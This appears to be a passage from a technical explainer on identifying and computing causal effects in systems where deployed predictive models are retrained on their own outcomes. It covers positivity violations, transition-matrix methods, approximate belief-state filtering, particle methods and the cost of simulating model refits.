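The theorem assumes structural stationarity but not parameter tying, so it would still apply if a recession changed the parameters. A new arrow partway through the record would violate structural stationarity, and one may have appeared when Google began to suggest related searches.

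A positive answer means only that someone who knew the exact distribution of the records at every step could calculate the effect. If the mechanisms change over time, a bank observes each quarter's distribution only once. Even with repeated observations, the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to a quantity called the condition number, which for some graphs is exponential in their size. Jahn and colleagues leave open whether recurring arrows keep the condition number small, and whether constant mechanisms would allow a faster calculation of the effect itself.

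### Calculating the effect with transition matrices

An earlier method by Blondel, whose example of two roads between two cities appeared at the start, does calculate the effect, for a narrower class of graphs. It works best when hidden causes act only within a single time slice. Let the transition matrix $T$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state of the system to each other state in one ordinary step. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states at step 0. If somebody intervenes at step $s$, the distribution $k$ steps later is

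$$p_{s+k}=T^{k-1}A\,T^{s-1}p_0,$$

where $A$ covers the two steps from just before the intervention to just after it. Summing over the other variables gives the distribution of the outcome.

Only $A$ requires the ID algorithm, which runs on a graph of four slices. After that the system follows its ordinary transitions again, because the intervention adds no information once an analyst knows the full state one step later. Predicting the delay 100 days ahead instead of 10 takes 90 more matrix multiplications and no further causal analysis. In the traffic example, three yes-or-no variables give 8-by-8 matrices. Blondel uses one matrix for weekdays and another for weekends, so the mechanisms may change as long as each day's matrix is known.

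Hidden causes that link different time slices remove this convenience. In another of Blondel's examples, one hidden cause connects traffic on the first road to traffic on the second road a day later, and another connects the second road to the third the day after. The next day's traffic can then still depend on the intervention even when the full state of the current day is known. The transition probabilities therefore keep changing after the intervention, and each step requires running the algorithm again on a longer graph.

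The first version of the method also missed some identifiable effects, because it had to identify the intervention's effect on every variable in the next slice. If a hedge blocked identification for even one irrelevant variable, the method failed. Blondel's complete version considers only variables that affect the outcome.

These methods need to reach back only as far as chains of hidden causes extend from the intervened variable, plus one slice. In the bank's example, the chain runs from $\theta_1$ to $D_0$ to $Y_1$, so 3 quarters are enough, rather than 524,288. But economic shocks often persist. If each quarter's defaults share a hidden cause with the next quarter's, the chain runs through the whole history. Blondel excludes this case, so many retraining loops need the method of Jahn and colleagues, whose bound covers it but is not yet practical.

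### Deterministic retraining and the missing probabilities

All these algorithms also assume positivity. One reason, as *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out, is that their derivations cancel factors, going from $P_1Q=P_2Q$ to $P_1=P_2$, which is valid only if $Q$ is not zero.

Kivva and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. In their example, two treatments $X_1$ and $X_2$ always have the same value. Each affects its own outcome, and the outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ share a hidden cause. A company that always deploys the same model in two regions would produce such records. Suppose that it asks what would happen with model 0 in the first region and model 1 in the second. The algorithm reports that the effect is identifiable and returns

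$$P(y_1\mid x_1,x_2)\,P(y_2\mid y_1,x_1,x_2),$$

which conditions on a combination that never occurs. Kivva and colleagues construct two sets of mechanisms that produce identical records. Under the proposed deployment, the two regions' outcomes agree with probability 4/9 in one case and 5/9 in the other. (The paper gives these as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0, which are half as large.)

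Automatic retraining has the same problem at every step. If $\theta_{t+1}$ is a fixed function of $D_t$ and $\theta_t$, most combinations of data and next model have probability zero. Chen and Darwiche (2024) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* that a positivity assumption can contradict a deterministic rule in the graph. No set of mechanisms then satisfies both, so every effect counts as identifiable only because no mechanisms exist that could give it different values. An analyst who runs standard software on a retraining graph may get such an answer.

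Shpitser and Pearl show that Pearl's rules remain valid under a weaker assumption, which requires only that every treatment value have a non-zero probability given the treatment's recorded parents. Other variables can be deterministic. For example, suppose the treatment is the choice of model, and a company chooses each month's model at random from two candidates. This satisfies the condition, even though the predictions are still a fixed function of features and model. If code picks the model from the data, the treatment is deterministic given its parents and the condition fails. Some positivity is always necessary. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment can affect the outcome, its effect is not identifiable unless every value of the treatment sometimes occurs.

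Knowing that a variable is deterministic can also make an effect identifiable. Suppose caseworkers saw a risk score that nobody stored, and the score influenced both their decision and the outcome. Normally, the effect of the decision would then be unidentifiable. But if the score was a fixed function of recorded features, people with the same features had the same score, so comparing them removes the confounding, even if the analyst doesn't know the function. Chen and Darwiche's method removes the score from the graph and draws arrows from its causes directly to its effects, after which the usual algorithm applies. The decision must still vary among people with the same features.

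By the same reasoning, a company that logs the features and the model version doesn't need to store a deterministic prediction, provided that the prediction is neither the treatment nor the outcome in question and the positivity assumptions don't involve it. Chen and Darwiche also reduce the general problem to ordinary identification under very weak positivity conditions. They call for new algorithms, since existing ones assume stronger conditions.

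Other relaxations change which effect is estimated. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) considers policies that shift each person's treatment, such as raising every interest rate by a quarter of a point, instead of setting everyone's to one value. Estimating the effect of such a policy requires only that the records could contain the shifted values for the same kind of person. A lender that varied its rates a little might meet this condition, but one that used a fixed pricing formula would not. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026) extends the condition to plans that unfold over time, requiring that any history possible under the new policy was also possible under the old one.

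Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. A combination missing only by chance, as some were in the 751 steps of the video recommender simulation, can appear in a longer record, but one that the bank's retraining code rules out never will.

### Simulating forward, and reasoning back from what happened

An analyst who knows the mechanisms, or is willing to assume them, needs only computing time to calculate an effect. To predict forward, the analyst samples a starting population and model, then samples each later variable given its causes, in order, to the end of the horizon. To simulate an intervention, the analyst replaces one of the mechanisms. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and 1,000 simulated histories estimate a probability near 50% to within about 3 percentage points.

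Many questions also require reasoning back from what happened. A bank that has seen twelve quarters of defaults may want to know how much hidden financial stress its borrowers are under now, or what this year's defaults would have been without the last refit. Simulating many histories and keeping those that match the record becomes impractical as the record grows. If one in ten of the remaining histories matches each new quarter, only one in a trillion matches all twelve.

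The standard alternative is to carry forward a belief state, the distribution of the current state given everything observed so far. Each step updates it for the passage of time and then for the new observation. With 20 yes-or-no variables that persist between steps, such as whether a borrower has a job, savings or other debts, the exact belief state is a table with $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ entries, and with 30 it has over a billion. Boyen and Koller (1999) note that this growth makes exact methods impractical even when the network is compact. Variables that start out independent affect one another over time, so the table soon has no simpler form.

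In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013, originally 1998), Boyen and Koller replace the table with an approximation at every step. For example, treating the 20 variables as four independent groups of five takes $4\times32=128$ entries. Each update makes the groups slightly dependent again, and the method discards that dependence before the next step. In their monitoring task, this was orders of magnitude faster and lost little accuracy.

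One might expect errors from thousands of such steps to pile up. They stay bounded because the process itself is random and gradually erases the difference between a right and a wrong belief about the past. Suppose that each approximation adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and that each step of the process removes at least a share $\gamma$ of the existing error. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le(1-\gamma)\,e_t+\varepsilon,$$

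and the error never exceeds $\varepsilon/\gamma$ if it starts below that level. Observations do not undo this, since on average they do not increase the error. This is the same arithmetic as the horizon rule for converging models.

The share $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions from any two current states. A yes-or-no variable that keeps its value 95% of the time has an overlap of 0.1, so the error can reach ten times what a single step adds. For a group of five such variables, the smallest overlap is about 0.002. Larger groups therefore have a weaker guarantee, even though they add less error at each step.

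Retraining weakens the guarantee further. If the deployed model is part of the state and each data set is large, two different models today lead to distributions over tomorrow's model that barely overlap, so $\gamma$ is close to zero even in a loop that steadily brings the models closer together. The error may still be small, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

In some networks, even one exact update requires too much computation. *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (Murphy and Weiss, 2001) avoids that update by working with independent factors throughout.

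Particle methods make no assumption about independence. An analyst starts with, say, 1,000 simulated states, moves each one forward a step, and weights it by the probability of the actual observation given that state. The analyst then redraws 1,000 states in proportion to the weights, which tends to replace implausible states with copies of plausible ones. The share of the new states in which borrowers have savings estimates the probability that they do.

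The error falls with the square root of the number of particles, but many hidden variables or very precise observations can leave nearly all the weight on a few particles. Weights also become unstable when multiplied over many steps, as they do when reweighting loan records, and redrawing the particles only partly fixes this. After enough rounds of redrawing, all 1,000 particles may descend from a single particle at step 1. The estimate for step 1 then rests on one simulated value, though the particles can still describe the present well.

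### The price of refitting inside a simulation

For most systems, simulating a history one step forward takes almost no computation. In a retraining loop, each step includes fitting a model to that history's own data, so a study of 1,000 histories over 20 steps needs 20,000 model fits. If each fit takes a tenth of a second, as it might for a small logistic regression, the study takes about 33 minutes on one machine. At a minute per fit it takes two weeks, and at a day per fit, 55 years.

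A bank that only wants to infer the state of its borrowers from its own past can avoid refitting models, because it already has the models it deployed and can insert them into every particle. It has to refit models when the question involves ones that never existed.

Comparing two retraining rules doubles the number of fits. The analyst can offset much of this increase by giving both rules the same random applicants and shocks. If the results under the two rules then have a correlation of 0.9, estimating their difference to the same precision takes a tenth as many histories as it would with independent draws. Larger reductions in computation require a simpler loop.

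| Version of the loop | Model fits for the study | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 20,000 | Nothing |
| Model summarised by a few numbers | Perhaps 300, to learn how the summary changes | Differences between models with the same summary |
| Large-population limit | 20 | Chance variation between histories |
| Linear equations with normal noise | None | Cutoffs, yes-or-no outcomes, multiple stable points |

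A summary might be the model's approval rate and error rate in each of two groups. The analyst fits the model a few hundred times on varied data sets, learns how the summary depends on the data, and then uses that relationship instead of training the model. The summary must contain everything that affects the next refit. For the police patrols, an area's share of past incidents is not enough, because the next refit also depends on the number of incidents. The learned relationship may also fail when the loop reaches data unlike any in the original fits, and the study is often meant to explore such data.

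The large-population limit replaces each random data set with the distribution it came from. Every history with the same start is then identical, so one run of 20 fits is enough. This loses little accuracy in a loop that converges, because with 100,000 people per step, chance moves an average by only a fraction of a percentage point. The limit fails when the loop amplifies small differences. In the example of users who leave a service, two equal groups stay equal in the limit. With 100,000 real users, chance would create an imbalance of about 0.3%, which grows by 10% per step and reaches 30% in under 50 steps. For the police urn with equal crime rates, the limit leaves patrols at their starting shares, but the real urn can end with almost any division.

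If every mechanism is linear and all noise is normal, the belief state is a normal distribution. For 20 variables it consists of 20 averages and 210 variances and covariances, which the Kalman filter updates exactly. But a bank's cutoff is not linear, and neither is ordinary retraining. The coefficients of a least-squares regression are a linear function of the outcomes only while the features stay the same, so retraining stops being linear once applicants change their records in response to the model. Apart from special cases in which every model is stable, a linear loop has at most one stable point, so it cannot represent the intensive-care example, which has two.

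An analyst can test any of these shortcuts against 20 full histories, which take 400 model fits. Twenty histories are too few to estimate how often a rare event occurs, but enough to show whether the shortcut's results have diverged from the full histories by step 5 or by step 15.
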